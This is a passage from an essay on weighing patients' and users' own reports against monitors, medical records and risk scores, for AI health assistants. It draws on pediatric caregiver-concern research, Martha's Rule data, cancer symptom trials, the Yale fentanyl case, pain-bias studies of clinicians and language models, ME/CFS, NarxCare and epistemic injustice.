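
(6.9 / 93.1) ÷ (1.8 / 98.2) ≈ 4.04

It fell to 1.72 (95 per cent interval 1.40 to 2.11) after the researchers adjusted for abnormal vital signs, triage category, age, arrival by ambulance and several other factors. Much of the original link therefore came from parents worrying about children who already looked ill to the staff. Monash University's *A parent's intuition for their child's health is hard to beat* quotes Mills giving the unadjusted figure, that these children were around four times more likely to need intensive care. The 1.72 is more useful when a parent and a monitor disagree, because it estimates what the parent's worry adds once the vital signs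 are known.

Mills and her co-authors write that concern was more strongly associated with intensive care than any abnormal vital sign was. Their university's press release makes a weaker claim, that the association was "as strong". Both compare concern with one vital sign at a time, such as a fast heart rate, whereas a nurse looks at all of them together.

Of the 1,898 cases with both a worried caregiver and an abnormal vital sign, the worry came first in only 19 per cent. In those cases it came a median of 7.3 hours earlier, which is a long time in sepsis, the body's dangerous reaction to an infection.

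A parent's lack of worry is much weaker evidence than a parent's worry. The percentages imply that about 680 children went into intensive care, and that slightly more than half of them had caregivers who never said they were worried. Don't Forget the Bubbles reports that 98.2 per cent of the children without a worried caregiver stayed out of intensive care, but that figure is high mainly because few children need intensive care.

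The study covered only one health service, two thirds of the eligible visits had no recorded answer, and the researchers didn't adjust for long-term illness. Staff were also supposed to act when a caregiver said they were worried, so some children may have reached intensive care partly because a caregiver spoke up. Doctors are less likely to put a child on a ventilator because a caregiver is worried, and 1.1 per cent of the children with worried caregivers needed one, compared with 0.2 per cent of the rest. There were too few deaths to tell whether they followed the same pattern.

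Parents were describing their child rather than themselves, so first-person authority doesn't explain why their answers were useful. They know what the child is normally like, so they are well placed to judge the change the question asks about. It probably matters that nobody asked them to name an illness or guess a temperature. If a mother says "she's never like this", an assistant could likewise treat her report as evidence that still counts when a wearable's readings are normal.

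*Caregiver alignment with triage acuity levels* covers 2,126 children at two Swiss emergency departments. The caregiver's view of the urgency was consistent with the nurse's triage in 89 per cent of cases. Caregivers rated the child as more urgent than the nurse did in 7 per cent and less urgent in 4 per cent. The study didn't compare caregivers' ratings with what happened later, so it can't show who was right when caregivers and nurses disagreed.

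Nurses sometimes worry about a patient before they can explain why. In *The fifth vital sign?* (2019), Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues asked nurses on four adult wards to score their worry about each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of a shift and whenever it changed. On an average day, 0.15 per cent of patients deteriorated enough to need intensive care. The figure was 2.6 per cent after a score of 3 or 4, and 5.8 per cent after a 4. Reviewers who didn't know the scores examined 492 cases in which a nurse had suspected deterioration, and confirmed it in 77 per cent. Nurses in their first year were right in 68 per cent of cases, and the others in 79 per cent.

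Romero-Brufau and colleagues point out that the nurses' worry score predicted transfers to intensive care better than most published early warning scores, which are formulas based on vital signs. However, they didn't run such a formula on the same patients. The nurses could also see the vital signs, so their worry was partly based on the same data, along with how the patient looked and had behaved the week before.

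### Asking patients whether they feel worse

British hospitals monitor adult patients with the National Early Warning Score, which gives points for abnormal breathing, oxygen, blood pressure, heart rate, temperature and alertness. A high total triggers a review. The Patient Wellness Scale adds one question about how the patient feels compared with the last time staff asked. The five possible answers range from "much worse" to "much better".

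*Recognising and responding to clinical deterioration in acute hospitals* (Subbe, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study of 103 patients with an average age of 66. When patients said they felt worse or much worse, their wellness rating out of 10 was associated with their early warning score at the next observations, two to six hours later, and again at 24 hours. That would be valuable if patients felt worse before their vital signs changed, but the association alone doesn't show this, because a patient whose score was already high when they answered would probably still have a high score hours later.

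Subbe and colleagues had less success on four wards of a Welsh hospital. On four Friday afternoons they tried to ask all 448 patients whether they felt better or worse than the day before, and 172 answered. They conclude that the scale wasn't accessible to people who have dementia, struggle to communicate or are critically ill. About 55 of the patients who didn't answer fit that description, including 11 with dementia, 16 with delirium and 12 who were clinically unstable. Many more were asleep (82), away from their beds (41) or behind infection controls (44), and could have answered a question on a phone later. The 55 are more worrying because they include some of the people most likely to be getting worse, so an assistant shouldn't read a missing answer as "no change".

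The answers they did get weren't significantly linked to whether a patient's early warning score had risen or fallen since the day before. The older study looked at scores after the answer, so the two results don't really contradict each other. If people do feel a decline before it affects their vital signs, their answers needn't match how their scores have already changed. A sample of 172 could also be too small to detect a modest link. Neither study reports whether people who felt worse were more likely to need intensive care or to die.

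A recorded answer may not be the patient's. After the hospital added the question to its monitors, the researchers watched staff take observations on 40 patients. Staff filled in an answer for 22, but one healthcare assistant did so for four of them without asking. The other 18 patients had temporary staff who didn't know about the new question and ignored it. An AI assistant that reads "feels the same" in a hospital record could mistake a worker's guess for a self-report.

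### Who makes a Martha's Rule call

Martha Mills died of sepsis in 2021, aged 13, after she fell off her bike and injured her pancreas. Her family had told hospital staff that she was getting worse. A coroner ruled that she would probably have survived if the hospital had moved her to intensive care earlier. Hospitals in England are now introducing Martha's Rule, which requires staff to ask patients how they feel at least once a day. Patients, families and staff can also phone for a rapid review by a different team.

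NHS England's *Martha's Rule* counts 16,160 calls between September 2024 and May 2026. Of these, 4,986 (about 31 per cent) concerned acute deterioration, and 2,965 of those led to a change in treatment, including 664 in which the patient moved to intensive care or another form of specialist care. Healthcare Today's *Martha's Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026) reports that the total number of calls had passed 19,000 by July 2026 and that every emergency department in England should have the scheme by March 2028.

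Between June 2025 and May 2026, the early warning score alone would not have triggered a review in 82 per cent of the deterioration calls. Of the patients in those calls, 14 per cent needed a transfer and 55 per cent needed some other change in treatment.

The calls come disproportionately from patients with low scores, however good the score is, because people call when they think nobody is responding. If a patient's score is high, a review should already be on its way, so the family has less reason to call. We therefore can't conclude from the calls that the score misses four out of five deteriorating patients. To find out how many it misses, NHS England would also need to count the patients who deteriorated with a high score and no call. NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) records only 1,180 calls that month, when hospitals typically admit about 1.5 million people.

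The March report also breaks the calls down by who made them.

| Caller | Calls, September 2024 to March 2026 | Share that concerned acute deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 29% |
| Patient | 1,862 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 60% |

A low share of deterioration calls doesn't measure how often patients were wrong about their own health. Staff may be better at recognising deterioration, but a patient who is deteriorating fast may be unable to phone, and families use the number for other unresolved problems. Many of those problems were real. In the figures to May, 4,208 calls got staff to address clinical concerns such as a delayed scan or a missed medicine.

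When the early warning score taken before the call would also have triggered a review, 21 per cent of patients needed a transfer, compared with 14 per cent when it wouldn't have. A low score was therefore not a good reason to ignore the caller. NHS England warns against using these data to compare the score with the calls, which is reasonable because nothing suggests that the responding teams were unaware of the score when they chose a treatment. Still, we would expect this pattern if the caller and the score each add some information.

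Calls also depend on who knows about the number and feels able to use it. Patients from the most deprived fifth of areas accounted for 25.8 per cent of deterioration calls but 21.3 per cent of hospital care. Patients in the "other" ethnic category accounted for 2.0 per cent of the calls and 2.9 per cent of the care. In Melbourne, staff were supposed to ask every family, which should reduce this selection, but didn't remove it because many visits had no recorded answer. An assistant can likewise either ask users how they feel or wait for them to complain.

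NHS England thinks the scheme is saving lives. Some of the 664 transfers probably saved lives, but without a comparison group we can't tell how many of those patients would have reached intensive care anyway. Researchers began a three-year national evaluation in July 2026.

### Patients and clinicians rate the same symptoms

Cancer researchers have compared patients' reports with clinicians' more directly. In 2005 and 2006, a team at Memorial Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center in New York enrolled 163 people who were starting chemotherapy for lung cancer. At each visit, the patients rated six symptoms on a touch screen before seeing a doctor or nurse, who rated the same symptoms separately. Both also gave a Karnofsky score, a rating from 0 to 100 of how well someone manages everyday life. A score of 70 means a person can look after themselves but can't work or carry on as normal. The researchers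 followed the patients for a year on average, and 67 died.

The table shows how strongly each rating was associated with the risk of death. A hazard ratio of 2 means that, at any given time, people who had reached that level of the rating were dying at about twice the rate of people who hadn't.

| Level reached | Hazard ratio when patients gave the rating | Hazard ratio when clinicians gave it |
|---|---|---|
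| At least moderate fatigue | 1.46 (could be chance) | 2.75 |
| At least moderate nausea | 1.27 (could be chance) | 2.07 |
| Severe pain | 2.18 | 2.29 |
| Karnofsky score of 70 or less | 1.40 (could be chance) | 6.39 |

Clinicians' ratings predicted outcomes much better than patients' on the Karnofsky score and clearly better on fatigue. Clinicians knew how far the cancer had spread and had watched many other patients decline, so a doctor who recorded "severe fatigue" may have been giving a prognosis as well as noting a symptom. Clinicians rated fatigue as severe in 17 per cent of patients, while 37 per cent of patients reported severe fatigue themselves. The patients were presumably describing how tired they felt, which is what they had been asked.

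Pain is the exception, and an important one for an assistant. Patients' reports of severe pain predicted death about as well as clinicians' reports, even though patients had no scans or medical training to draw on. Clinicians' ratings of moderate pain were also a significant predictor of emergency visits, while patients' ratings were not.

The patients' ratings agreed better than the clinicians' with a general questionnaire about daily health, and the researchers concluded that patients reflect everyday health better while clinicians predict serious events better. Their data support the claim about clinicians well, at least for fatigue and the Karnofsky score. The claim about patients is harder to judge because patients also filled in the questionnaire, and someone having a bad morning will give gloomy answers to both. But it's not obvious who else could describe a patient's daily life.

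Adding the patients' reports to the clinicians' didn't improve the prediction of death in this small group from a single hospital. In *Patient self-reports of symptoms and clinician ratings as predictors of overall cancer survival*, Quinten and colleagues (2011) used data from 2,279 patients in 14 trials and found that the two sets of ratings together predicted survival better than the clinicians' ratings alone.

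If a user with cancer says "I'm managing fine" but their medical records show signs of a steep decline, the records probably predict the next few months better than the user's statement does. But they don't show whether the user is in pain today. An assistant also has less information than those clinicians did, because it can read the records but has never seen the patient in person.

### What happens when someone acts on the reports

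A report that isn't the best predictor can still be useful if it reaches someone in time for them to help. Trials have tested this with patient-reported outcomes, which are symptom or health ratings taken directly from patients without anyone else interpreting them.

Basch, Schrag and colleagues (2025) give the final results of the PRO-TECT trial in *Symptom monitoring with electronic patient-reported outcomes during cancer treatment*. They randomly assigned 52 oncology practices to either usual care or a weekly symptom survey, and enrolled 1,191 people with metastatic cancer (cancer that has spread). The system alerted the care team if a patient reported a severe or worsening symptom. Patients completed 91.5 per cent of the surveys, a high rate for people this ill.

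Over a year, patients in the survey group averaged 1.02 emergency visits and the others averaged 1.30. The survey group's physical function also took longer to deteriorate, a median of 12.6 months compared with 8.5. Survival was similar in the two groups, with a hazard ratio for death of 0.99 and an interval from 0.83 to 1.17.

In an earlier trial at Memorial Sloan-Kettering, published in 2017, 766 patients with metastatic cancer received either usual care or regular symptom reporting. Those who reported their symptoms lived for a median of 31.2 months, five months longer than the others. Nurses there acted on about three quarters of the alerts. The results may differ because a specialist centre can respond to alerts in ways that an ordinary practice can't. Treatments had also changed by the time of PRO-TECT, the larger trial. The 2017 result may also have been partly luck, since its hazard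 ratio of 0.83 had a confidence interval that ran up to 0.99. The two trials don't necessarily contradict each other, because 0.83 is just inside the range that PRO-TECT allows, but PRO-TECT makes a big effect on survival unlikely.

Patients knew which group they were in, which may have biased their answers about physical function and quality of life. This knowledge is less likely to explain the fall in emergency visits.

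Both trials compared a system that collects patients' reports and sends alerts with ordinary care, in which a patient may wait weeks to mention that they can't keep food down. Neither compared the reports with sensor data. The benefit seems to depend on the alert. A cancer patient who tells an assistant every week that their nausea is getting worse could benefit far less than patients in PRO-TECT did if the assistant only offers sympathy and no nurse is alerted.

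### Athletes who feel tired

Coaches have wanted an objective test for overtraining for decades, and sports scientists have tried resting heart rate, heart rate variability, hormones, markers of muscle damage and oxygen use. Questionnaires about mood, stress and recovery are much cheaper. *Monitoring the athlete training response* (Saw, Main and Gastin, 2016) reviewed 56 studies that used both objective measures and questionnaires.

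The questionnaires tracked changes in training more sensitively and consistently than the objective measures did. Athletes' reported well-being usually fell when they trained harder and recovered when they eased off. The two kinds of measure generally didn't correlate with each other. This gives some support to the user who says they're exhausted on a morning when their recovery score is 92. If they have just had a hard week, how they feel is likely to reflect it at least as well as their heart data does.

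The review's subtitle, that subjective measures "trump" commonly used objective ones, is a little strong. The athletes had already been through the training load, so it wasn't a later outcome, and they knew about it when they answered. A rower who has just finished a hard fortnight of training expects to feel terrible and may answer accordingly, whereas a hormone level doesn't depend on what the rower thinks the answer should be. To show that questionnaires give better warning, researchers would have to follow athletes and see which measure predicted injuries, illness or bad races.

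Measurement has also improved since 2016, and a wristband that averages heart rate variability over a whole night probably gives a steadier figure than a single laboratory reading. Düking and colleagues (2021) pooled trials in which athletes adjusted their endurance training to their heart rate variability. On average, these athletes' performance improved only slightly more, if at all, than that of athletes on a fixed plan. A fixed plan is also easy to beat, so a comparison with athletes who trained according to how they felt would be more informative.

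A player who thinks the coach uses the morning questionnaire to pick the team has good reason to report sleeping well even after a bad night, and may be no more honest with an assistant the club supplies.

### Following software and ignoring it

Clinicians sometimes trust a good prediction too much, which can do harm, and sometimes ignore it, so it does no good.

Over-reliance on automated advice is called automation bias. For *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast X-rays using suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong on purpose. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 per cent to 46 per cent. A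 user who sees "you were stressed at three o'clock" has neither the radiologists' years of training nor an image to check.

Hospital prescribing systems warn doctors about allergies, interactions and doses. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of these warnings, depending on the study. Overriding them is often reasonable because many are irrelevant to the patient. Wong and colleagues (2021) examined a widely used sepsis prediction model at the University of Michigan's hospital. It raised alerts for 18 per cent of all patients but missed two thirds of those who had sepsis. A doctor who habitually dismissed its alerts would usually have been right, but would also have dismissed the ones that mattered.

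People seem to follow advice when it arrives as they are making a hard judgement and they can't easily check it. They ignore it when it keeps interrupting them and is usually wrong. An assistant could cause both problems in one user by presenting a weak stress score too confidently and mentioning it so often that the user has stopped reading its messages by the time it sends one about their glucose. Too much trust in software that scores a patient's risk of misusing opioids can leave someone without pain relief.

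Doctors don't always act on human warnings either. When a nurse's worry score rose during a shift in Romero-Brufau's study, the nurse nearly always called a doctor or another senior clinician. That person came to the bedside 29 per cent of the time for a score of 2, and only 43 per cent of the time for a score of 4, the highest. Some will have dealt with the problem by phone. But the nurses' warnings were right far more often than a typical drug alert is, so accuracy isn't the only thing that decides whether anyone responds to a warning.

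### Microsoft's diagnostic AI and the missing patient

*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes the strongest recent evidence that AI can reason about illness, an October study in *Science* of a system called MAI-DxO. The system and a group of generalist doctors each worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests until they settled on a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83 per cent of the time, and doctors with access to reference materials were right 36 per cent of the time. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO was right 80 per cent of the time and the doctors were right 47 per cent of the time.

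Those margins are large, and they matter here because a good diagnosis depends on knowing what to ask a patient. A system that asks about recent travel and detects that the answer doesn't fit the blood test does part of what an assistant must do when two sources disagree.

But no patient took part in the version of the test that Microsoft released in 2025. A language model answered questions from a written case. A doctor had written that case after the diagnosis was known, and had chosen which of the patient's remarks to include. The woman who says she has "just some cramps" when the pain feels like knives is either left out of a case like this or appears with the misunderstanding cleared up. The man who feels fine because he no longer notices low blood sugar is also left out, unless his doctor worked that out and wrote it down. MAI-DxO's results show that it can reason very well from facts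 that somebody else has checked, but not how much it would believe a patient whose account conflicted with a monitor, or whether it would be right to.

The format also prevented the doctors from seeing the patient slumped in a chair or hearing a mother say that her son is never like this. In Melbourne, that kind of evidence sometimes appeared hours before the vital signs changed.

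## Check whether the user is being disbelieved unfairly

The Melbourne parents' warnings were useful because staff asked for them and acted on the answers. In other places, staff don't ask, or don't believe the answers. A report can be good evidence and still get too little weight because of who gave it. An assistant can make this mistake itself, or repeat it by relying on medical records written by people who made it.

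### Fricker's two kinds of injustice

Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, describes a speaker who gets less credibility than they deserve because the hearer is prejudiced. Her main example is Tom Robinson, the Black defendant in *To Kill a Mockingbird*. The all-white jury convicts him although the physical evidence supports his account.

Under this definition, a hearer commits testimonial injustice when prejudice makes them believe the speaker less than the evidence warrants. Fricker uses "prejudice" to mean a judgement that resists contrary evidence because the person holding it has some emotional stake in it. A hearer who makes an honest mistake therefore commits no testimonial injustice, however much the mistake harms the speaker.

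Hermeneutical injustice happens before anyone has decided whether to believe the speaker. Someone can't understand or explain an experience because society lacks a concept for it, and it lacks the concept because people like them have had little say in shaping the language. Fricker discusses Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s to escape a professor's advances. Because the term "sexual harassment" didn't yet exist, she could only give "personal reasons" for leaving when she applied for unemployment benefit, and officials turned her down.

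Havi Carel and Ian James Kidd applied both ideas to illness in 2014. They argued that health workers often stereotype ill people as "cognitively unreliable, emotionally compromised, or existentially unstable" (quoted in *Epistemic solidarity in medicine and healthcare*). In *Epistemic Injustice and Illness* (2016), they also blame the way modern healthcare is organised. A doctor with ten minutes per patient may cut off a rambling account without holding any view about the patient.

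Daniel Buchman, Anita Ho and Daniel Goldberg extended the argument to chronic pain in 2017. Medicine ranks scans and blood tests above what patients say, so people whose pain doesn't appear on a scan start at a disadvantage. Patients also struggle to describe pain that the standard scales and questionnaires don't capture, as Kenis (2025) notes in *Appropriating Empowerment*. An app can create the same difficulty if its daily check-in offers "tired" but has no option for exhaustion that arrives a day after a short walk.

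Someone can also be treated unfairly by never being asked for their view. *Medical misogyny* describes people who don't ask because they assume the answer isn't worth having. An assistant that reads last night's data and tells the user how they must be feeling also fails to ask, though probably not out of prejudice.

### The egg retrievals at Yale

In an egg retrieval, a doctor passes a long needle through the wall of the vagina to reach the ovaries. Patients at Yale's fertility clinic were supposed to receive a sedative and fentanyl, a strong opioid, and to feel very little, but in 2020 many of them felt everything. The Hastings Center's *The Retrievals* reports that when they asked for more pain relief, staff told them they had already had the maximum legal dose.

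In fact, a nurse, Donna Monticone, was stealing the fentanyl for her own use. She drew it out of the vials with a syringe, replaced it with saline and returned the vials to the stock. Investigators found that about 75 per cent of the fentanyl given to patients from June to October 2020 contained saline, according to *Former Nurse Sentenced for Tampering with Fentanyl Vials* from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Connecticut. Some vials held diluted fentanyl and others held no drug.

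The journalist Susan Burton, who made a podcast about the case, describes several patients in WNYC's *'The Retrievals' Shows How Women's Pain Was Ignored*. One, Julia, passed out at home afterwards, went to an emergency department and phoned the clinic repeatedly. Her doctor eventually told her he was "not alarmed but perplexed", and she began to question her ability to judge what was happening to her. Another patient, an addiction researcher, guessed during her retrieval that a nurse was stealing the fentanyl. Nobody around her confirmed that anything was wrong, so she decided that perhaps her body didn't respond to the drug. She did tell the clinic in writing that her anaesthesia hadn't worked.

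The theft was discovered when an anaesthesiologist noticed a loose cap on a vial. Monticone pleaded guilty, and a judge ordered her to spend four weekends in prison and three months confined to her home, with three years of supervision. Yale paid $308,250 to settle allegations about its handling of controlled drugs. DEA's *Yale Agrees To Pay $308K To Resolve Allegations* lists 685 alleged breaches of record-keeping rules and discrepancies of 665 units in the clinic's drug stocks. Nearly 100 patients sued and later settled, according to ABC News' *Women settle lawsuits after Yale fertility nurse switched painkiller for saline*. Their lawyer says the thefts went on for years, but a Yale statement in Maine Public's *More patients sue Yale over fentanyl diversion* (2023) says they occurred between June and October 2020.

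A chart showing that a patient received fentanyl is normally good evidence that she did. But the chart records the drug named on the vial's label, which may not be what entered her bloodstream. It also can't show whether she is in pain. Even a patient who has had a full dose can be in agony, so when a supposedly sedated patient screams, the sensible conclusion is that the drug isn't working and somebody should find out why.

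The number of complaints should have made staff more suspicious than any single complaint did. Suppose that one patient in twenty has severe pain even with a proper dose. One complaint would then be unremarkable, but the chance of five of the next ten patients complaining would be about 1 in 16,000 if the fentanyl were good. An assistant talking to one user can't see a pattern like this, but the company that runs it often can, for instance if hundreds of users report that the same sensor is wrong in the same way.

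The theft doesn't explain all of the patients' pain. Burton notes that the clinic's normal pain relief was fairly light, and that fentanyl wears off too quickly for its absence to explain pain days later. It's also hard to prove why staff didn't believe the patients. *Key Roles of Epistemic Humility in OB/GYN Care of Patients* (Gillespie, 2025) treats the case as epistemic injustice and quotes a doctor who later asked a patient, "What's the big deal? I mean, you ended up pregnant". That remark suggests a misleading chart wasn't the only problem. But nobody can compare these women with men who had the same procedure, and nine of the twelve patients Burton interviewed were white, so we can't tell from this case how much race or sex contributed.

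### Unequal belief about pain

Experiments can isolate the effect of a patient's identity. Hoffman and colleagues (2016) gave 222 white American medical students and junior doctors written cases about a Black patient and a white patient, and asked how much pain each was in. They also asked whether statements such as "Black people's skin is thicker than white people's" were true. About half the participants accepted at least one false statement as possibly true. This half rated the Black patient's pain lower than the white patient's and recommended less accurate treatment for it. The others rated the Black patient's pain higher and recommended equally accurate treatment for both patients. The bias came from people with particular mistaken beliefs, so teaching might fix it.

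Much of the evidence on sex differences comes from emergency departments. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, summarise a study of men and women with similar pain scores. In that study, 60 per cent of women and 67 per cent of men received pain relief, and 45 per cent of women and 56 per cent of men received an opioid. Guzikevits and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap in 21,851 discharge notes from two countries, and it persisted after they adjusted for patients' reported pain scores. Both male and female doctors prescribed less to women.

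Patients can be treated differently even when they are believed equally, because they differ in their conditions and in which drugs they want. Guzikevits and colleagues therefore also gave 109 nurses written cases, and the nurses judged the pain less intense when the patient was a woman. Together, the two results make it likely that some of the treatment gap comes from disbelief.

Language models learned from text produced by this same medical system, so they might have picked up its habits. Young and Matthews tested 17 models in 24 configurations, changing only the patient's race and sex, which they either stated or implied with a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons showed a reliable difference, and pain ratings for different groups were equivalent to within one point out of ten. Decisions about opioids were less certain, since an earlier, smaller study couldn't rule out differences of about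 20 percentage points. Responses varied far more between models than between patient groups. The same white male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6 to 93 per cent of responses, depending on the configuration.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't quite test whether models believe people. In six of the cases, the main versions described how the patient behaved, such as pacing or guarding a limb, but left out the patient's own pain rating. A model could estimate pain equally well for everyone and still doubt some people more when their reports conflict with sensor readings. Young and Matthews also cite an audit of emergency triage in which a patient's race made no harmful difference to the models' decisions, but a psychiatric history, homelessness or substance use did. Another audit found that stigmatising language in the notes pushed models towards less aggressive care. An assistant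 that treats Black and white users alike could still distrust users whose medical records describe them as "drug-seeking".

### The long dispute over ME/CFS

People with myalgic encephalomyelitis, also called chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS), have exhaustion that rest doesn't relieve and even modest effort makes worse, often a day or more later. Standard tests usually find nothing wrong. In 1955 a similar illness spread among nearly 300 people, mostly staff, at the Royal Free Hospital in London. In 1970 two psychiatrists, McEvedy and Beard, argued from old case notes that it had been mass hysteria, partly because it had mainly affected women.

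For decades afterwards, doctors prescribed exercise while many patients said it made them worse. In the largest trial, PACE (2011, 641 patients), those who gradually increased their exercise or had cognitive behavioural therapy rated their fatigue and physical function as moderately better than those who had only specialist medical care did. NICE, which writes treatment guidelines for England, had recommended graded exercise since 2007. It withdrew that advice in 2021, after judging the evidence to be of low or very low quality and hearing from patients who said the treatment had harmed them.

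PACE relied mainly on questionnaires, and it was patients who objected, so this was not a dispute between doctors who trusted instruments and patients who trusted their own experience. The patients pointed out that participants knew which treatment they were getting, that the therapies encouraged participants to think differently about their symptoms, and that a fitness test showed no real benefit. Their position was consistent, because a questionnaire filled in after months of encouragement is weaker evidence than many people independently reporting the same relapse.

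In 2025 the DecodeME study compared the DNA of 15,579 people with ME/CFS with that of about 260,000 others and found differences in eight regions. These differences make it harder to argue that biology has nothing to do with the illness, although they don't explain it.

Judging an illness to be hysteria because women have it comes close to a textbook case of testimonial injustice. *Striking the balance with epistemic injustice in healthcare*, which discusses ME/CFS, treats being ill as a negatively stereotyped status in itself. But not every disagreement with ME/CFS patients was unfair. Patients know that they are exhausted and that the exhaustion follows exertion, but they have no special knowledge of whether a virus caused it. A doctor can therefore accept their account of the symptoms and still question their explanation of the cause. An assistant should make the same distinction. If a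 user with ME/CFS says that walks make them crash, a good recovery score after a walk is no reason to suggest a longer one, because the crash may not have started yet.

### How an opioid risk score outranks a patient

Most US states keep databases of prescriptions for controlled drugs. NarxCare, a commercial product, turns these records into scores for each patient, including an overdose risk score. Pozzi (2023), in *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning*, examines the case of Kathryn. A hospital discharged her in July 2020 while she was still unwell, and staff told her the risk scores in her chart were high. She knew she had never misused drugs, but she couldn't persuade anyone. Maia Szalavitz's article in *Wired*, Pozzi's source for the case, gives a likely explanation. Kathryn had sick dogs, and the database listed their medicines under her name.

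Pozzi's argument explains how a number can come to count for more than a patient's word:

1. A doctor treating a broken arm can see the break on an X-ray. With much chronic pain there is nothing to see, so the doctor has to decide whether to trust the patient.
2. People making such decisions look for signs that someone is reliable, which Fricker calls markers of trustworthiness.
3. The risk score looks like an ideal marker, because it is numerical and seems neutral.
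4. Doctors also have reasons of their own to follow it. They are short of time, and the authorities can take action against those who prescribe too much.
5. The doctor therefore treats the score as a verdict on the patient's honesty, and refuses the drug.

The patient then has almost no way to object, which Pozzi calls a "contestability vacuum". She can't find the error, because the company doesn't reveal how it weights the data, and some patients never learn that they have a score. Denying that she misuses opioids doesn't help, since someone who did misuse them would deny it too. A second doctor might have overruled a prejudiced colleague, but here both doctors see the same score.

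Using the score to doubt Kathryn's pain is a further mistake. She said that she was in pain and that she had never misused opioids. The first is an experience claim, on which she had first-person authority. The second is about her past behaviour, and prescription records are relevant to it. A perfectly accurate score could show that opioids were too risky for her, but not that she wasn't in pain, and a patient who can't safely take opioids needs some other treatment.

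NarxCare also makes errors. *Privilege Under Review* (Hummel, 2026) describes a study that checked one of NarxCare's measures against a World Health Organization questionnaire about drug use. Patients whom the measure wrongly flagged were more likely to report disability, poor health and severe pain. This isn't surprising, because very ill people see more doctors and take more drugs, but it means that the errors tend to fall on those who most need relief. To judge the measure's accuracy, the researchers had to rely on patients' own answers, which the measure can override.

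### Two against one

In *Epistemic Injustice and Algorithmic Epistemic Injustice in Healthcare*, Byrnes and Spear (2023) worry that patients who already struggle to persuade a doctor will now also have to persuade a machine. They call this a "two against one" situation.

A score and a doctor's opinion may not be independent evidence. If a doctor reads the score first and then finds the patient unconvincing, the doctor's opinion adds little, because the score helped to form it. The same applies when an assistant reads a doctor's note, a score based on that doctor's prescriptions, and a summary that another model wrote from both. These look like three sources against the user, but they may all be based on one hurried appointment.

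Being outnumbered can also change what people believe about themselves. A test that contradicts someone's pain may make them doubt feelings they were right about, while a test that confirms it may give them the confidence to speak up. No AI was involved at Yale, but Laura Czar, one of the patients, tells NBC Connecticut's *Women Open Up About 'Torturous Pain'* that staff "made me doubt myself because nobody was listening". A user who hears every morning that they are well rested could stop mentioning their exhaustion, leaving the assistant with even less evidence that it was wrong.

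Machines can also provide evidence that supports a patient's report. In the knee X-ray study, a model trained on patients' reports found signs related to pain that doctors' grades had missed. Some critics reply that believing people only after a machine confirms their report isn't trust. They have a point, but a patient who needs a knee operation would probably still want the evidence.

### When disbelief is deserved

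Hummel thinks people accuse health AI of epistemic injustice too readily. Fricker's definition requires someone making the charge to show that prejudice caused the disbelief, and Hummel finds that writers often just assume it did. A doctor who follows a score because computers seem reliable is making an error, but not obviously out of prejudice.

He also collects arguments that believing someone less is sometimes correct. Morten Byskov holds that people suffer this kind of injustice only if they have relevant knowledge. Passengers care how a plane is flown, but the pilot doesn't wrong them by ignoring their advice. David Coady points out that if society has unjustly kept a group ignorant about a subject, its members may be less reliable on it. The injustice is then that they were kept ignorant, and believing them more wouldn't correct it. Brent Kious and colleagues, writing about psychiatry,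 argue that most of these worries are unfounded and that stressing them could seriously harm patients.

Believing a user too readily can do harm, as it would in the glucose case if the assistant accepted "I feel fine". Accepting a denial can also be a way of not listening, as when a doctor fully believes a woman who says she has "just some cramps" and so doesn't treat her.

The defenders have good replies to some of this. Pozzi agrees that doctors can discount a patient's statement when they have a valid reason. Awais Aftab, responding to Kious, says that epistemic justice means giving people's beliefs the credence they merit. On this view, telling the user about a glucose reading of 52 isn't unjust. Pozzi also draws on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's argument that an institution can exclude people without anyone deciding to. If so, a hospital could commit an injustice by adopting a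 bad score, even if none of its doctors is prejudiced. Hummel himself accepts that NarxCare does patients an injustice, because its scores are inaccurate and staff ignore people who know better. He also concedes that demanding evidence can be unfair, for instance when a condition like fibromyalgia doesn't show up on the accepted tests.

Fricker's definition also fits AI awkwardly, because it requires the hearer to have an emotional stake, and it isn't clear that a language model has one. Read strictly, the definition could mean that an assistant can never commit testimonial injustice, but a user who was wrongly disbelieved would lose just as much. For someone building an assistant, whether the user deserved to be believed is a more useful question than whether disbelieving them counts as an injustice. In the glucose case, the assistant has a good measurement of the thing in dispute, whereas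 Kathryn's doctors had a poor measurement of something else.

### When an employer or insurer can see the label

If a watch labels its owner as stressed and she disagrees, she can ignore the label, but she may have to dispute it if someone else can see it.

An employer who sees "stressed" next to an employee's name might promote someone else. She then has a good reason to say "I'm calm" whether or not it is true, so her statement becomes weaker evidence, but only because her employer can see the label. An insurer may have a reason to pick out the data that suits it. Suppose a man with ME/CFS claims disability benefit and his tracker shows 7,000 steps on Tuesday. That looks damning unless the insurer also checks Wednesday and Thursday, which he spent in bed. A prescriber who sees a risk score can withhold a drug. In these cases a false label harms the user much more than it would in a private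 app, so the company should demand better evidence before showing it to anyone, and often shouldn't show it at all.

The European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission interprets the exception narrowly in its guidelines, so an employer can't use it to monitor staff's stress levels in general, or to look for burnout or depression.

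The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices and heartbeats, so it doesn't apply to software that guesses an employee's mood from the wording of their emails. The Act also doesn't count pain and fatigue as emotions. A haulage company may therefore use a camera to detect drowsy drivers, which is sensible, but the ban also wouldn't stop a warehouse from using one to check whether a worker's back really hurts. Other laws, such as those on data protection and employment, might prevent that.

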